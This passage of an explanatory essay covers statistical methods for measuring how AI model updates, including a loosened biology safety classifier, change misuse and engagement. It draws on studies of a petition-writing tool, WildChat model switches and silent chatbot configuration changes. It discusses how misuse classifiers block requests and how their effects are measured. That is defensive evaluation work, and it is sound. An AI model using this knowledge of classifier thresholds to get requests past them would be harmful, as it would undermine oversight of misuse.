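"By as much" can mean by the same number of percentage points or by the same proportion, and in this example the choice reverses the result. Misuse on the cloud platforms rose by 0.02 points, or 10%. If misuse on Anthropic's own products would also have risen by 10% without the update, it would have reached 0.44%. It reached only 0.43%, so on the second reading the looser classifier appears to have prevented 100 cases of misuse per million accounts. Researchers can't tell from two months of data which reading is right. With a longer history, they could see whether the two rates used to rise by equal amounts or equal proportions.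 For Fable 5, that history is at most five weeks long, because the model returned on 1 July, and the cloud platforms got it back later.

There are good reasons to expect different trends. Students are more likely to use the apps than Bedrock, and they probably ask more biology questions when term begins. The apps and the API also handle flagged requests differently, so when flags fall by 85%, app users avoid some weaker answers, while many API users avoid outright refusals.

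A narrower comparison between developers on the Claude Platform and developers on the Claude Platform on AWS would be more convincing, because they probably do similar work with similar software and differ mainly in which company bills them. Researchers should also assign each account to the platform it used in July. Anthropic announced the update publicly on 7 August, so a teacher who was tired of fallbacks on another platform could have moved to the Claude app to benefit from it.

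People who never ask about biology are a useful check because the update couldn't change anything for them. If misuse among them also rose by 0.01 points more on Anthropic's own products than on the cloud platforms, something other than the classifier probably caused the difference. Subtracting their result from that of biology users gives a *triple difference*, which allows the platforms to have different trends as long as the gap between those trends is the same for both kinds of user.

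Even with millions of accounts, a single update creates only two groups to compare. If a fraud ring happened to discover the Claude app in August, the estimate would count the ring's misuse as an effect of the classifier. The usual standard errors don't allow for this because they treat the accounts as independent draws. The same problem would arise if a court assigned one judge to an entire city instead of assigning judges case by case.

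Anthropic would also have to count misuse with the same classifier before and after the update, or misuse on its own products would seem to fall that day. The estimate would mostly describe people whom the old version had blocked by mistake, since Anthropic still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5.

### A petition tool that reached Australia eleven weeks late

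Researchers have used a staggered release to measure the effects of an AI product, though not its effect on misuse. In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The United States, Britain and Canada had full access from 2 October, and Australia got it eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1.5 million petitions and uses Australia as the comparison group.

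The tool changed the petitions a great deal. The median petition grew by 54 words, from about 110, and its reading level rose by about a grade and a half. The average similarity between pairs of petitions also rose by 23%. But the petitions did not attract more support. The share that got a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.4 to +1.3. This interval rules out more than a slight improvement, but the tool may have had no effect or done some harm.

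These are effects of assignment, meaning access to the tool, because the researchers knew which countries had it but not which writers used it. Based on their own detector, they estimated that the tool had written over half of the petitions in the countries with access, which would make the first stage very strong.

Several decisions in the Change.org study would carry over to a study of safeguards. The researchers checked that the countries had followed parallel trends over the 65 weeks before the site began testing the tool. They left out the following 26 weeks, when Change.org was running an A/B test and outsiders couldn't see who had access. Because results that rely on a single comparison country are fragile, they also built a combined comparison from several countries, including New Zealand and India, and got consistent results.

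The researchers couldn't apply the method to participation, meaning how many people write petitions at all, because the countries' trends had already diverged before the tool existed. They instead forecast participation from past patterns and found no clear difference between the forecast and what happened. A study of misuse would depend heavily on similar outcomes, such as whether people come back, and a company might well find that these are the outcomes whose trends aren't parallel across its platforms or countries.

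A second analysis followed 4,611 people who wrote two petitions. The odds of getting a comment were 25% lower on the second petition among people who gained access to the tool in between, 34% lower among people who had it both times, and an estimated 18% lower among people who never had it, although that last drop could be due to chance. The researchers take the 25% drop as further evidence that the tool didn't help. But the other two groups suggest that second petitions do worse in general, perhaps because people who had an unusually successful first petition are more likely to write another, so the tool may not have caused all of the drop.

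### When everyone switches on the same day

Many new versions are released worldwide at once. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, explains why the standard methods fail in this case. Difference-in-differences needs a group without the new version, and there is none. Comparing the days just before and just after the launch also fails, because advertising and press coverage start at the same time.

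Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tried a comparison over time anyway in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They used WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT's models over about a year, during which the site switched models several times. The researchers wanted to know whether newer versions, trained on more recent human writing, narrow the range of ideas that people express.

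They used a *regression kink design*, which measures a sudden change in a trend's slope instead of a jump in its level. If harmful requests had been rising by 20 a week and began to rise by only 10 a week on the day of a switch, the kink would be −10 a week. The method assumes that all other influences on the trend change smoothly.

At all three switches with enough data, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages began to fall faster or stopped rising. The site usually switched models some time after OpenAI released them, which makes it less likely that publicity caused the change. The evidence from following individual users is weaker. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety fell after a switch, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).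 Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage, say they don't know why the drops occur, and suggest that AI companies run randomised tests.

Researchers could use the same method to count harmful requests in such logs. However, a change in the trend when a new model version arrives would not show that refusals caused it, because a new version changes much else.

It also requires knowing when the switch took place. WildChat's operators knew because they ran the site, but an outsider studying a consumer app may not. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days and found three changes with little or no visible sign on the screen. On six days in September, interrupted by one normal day, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training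 data and wrote comments about 16% longer. Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before its successor appeared, for no known reason. Mistral moved its users to a new system in phases and switched the study's account on 27 September. The answers changed sharply that day, but the most visible sign was a renamed menu option.

Wrong dates make an update's effect look smaller than it is. If a third of the days that a researcher labels "before" already had the new version, a before-and-after comparison will find only two thirds of the true change. Vasilyev also used only one account per service, so the changes may not have reached all users. The companies themselves know the dates, so a configuration that comes and goes within a week could be quite informative to them, because few other influences on users would start and stop on the same days.

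### Comparing users of the same version

Tribbia, who works at Google, proposes a way to do without a group that missed the release. A new version may improve more at coding than at fiction, so programmers and novelists get different benefits from it on the same day. The method gives each person a score for the quality they experience:

quality for user i = sum over all tasks of (i's earlier share of that task × the version's score on it)

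In Tribbia's simulated data, the quality score rises to 4.41 for coding and 3.77 for creative writing. The weighted average is 4.28 for someone who spends 80% of the time coding and 20% writing, and 3.90 for someone with the opposite mix. The method then tests whether people with higher averages use the product on more days than others on the same version. Advertising and press coverage do not bias this comparison as long as they affect both kinds of user equally.

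The shares come from the first seven weeks and stay fixed, so that people who took up coding because the model had improved at it don't distort the comparison. Tribbia tested the method on 100,000 simulated users with a known effect, and it recovered between 81% and 88% of that effect. It recovered 62% when the shares changed over time and 63% when the versions weren't separated.

The shortfall arises mostly because seven weeks of use don't perfectly predict what someone does later. A standard correction for such errors brought the main estimate to 102% of the true value. But it made other estimates worse, moving the estimated effect on session length from 99% of the true value to 115%, and the effect on the risk of leaving from 136% to 158%.

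The simulation couldn't test the most important assumption, because Tribbia built the data to satisfy it. The assumption is that people with different tasks would otherwise have behaved alike over time, after adjusting for things like their earlier activity. Real programmers may open the product every working day because their job requires it, and coding scores were higher than writing scores in both the first and last simulated versions. A working habit could then look like an effect of quality in the method's results.

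A company could adapt the idea to the biology update without comparing platforms. Suppose the old classifier flagged 90% of biology requests and the new one flags 85% fewer, or 13.5%. The share of all requests flagged would fall by about 38 points for a student who asks about biology half the time, and stay the same for an accountant who never asks about it. The company could then test whether later misuse changed more among users like the student than among users like the accountant, who use the same app and got the update on the same day.

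The method would have to measure each person's interest in biology before Fable 5 existed, because people whose questions were blocked in July may have stopped asking them. It would also work only if misuse among students and accountants would have followed parallel trends without the update, which the start of the school year makes doubtful. It would also misclassify the people of greatest concern. Someone trying to make a virus more transmissible asks about biology constantly, so the method would count that person among those who gained the most from the update, even though the new classifier still blocks nearly everything they ask.
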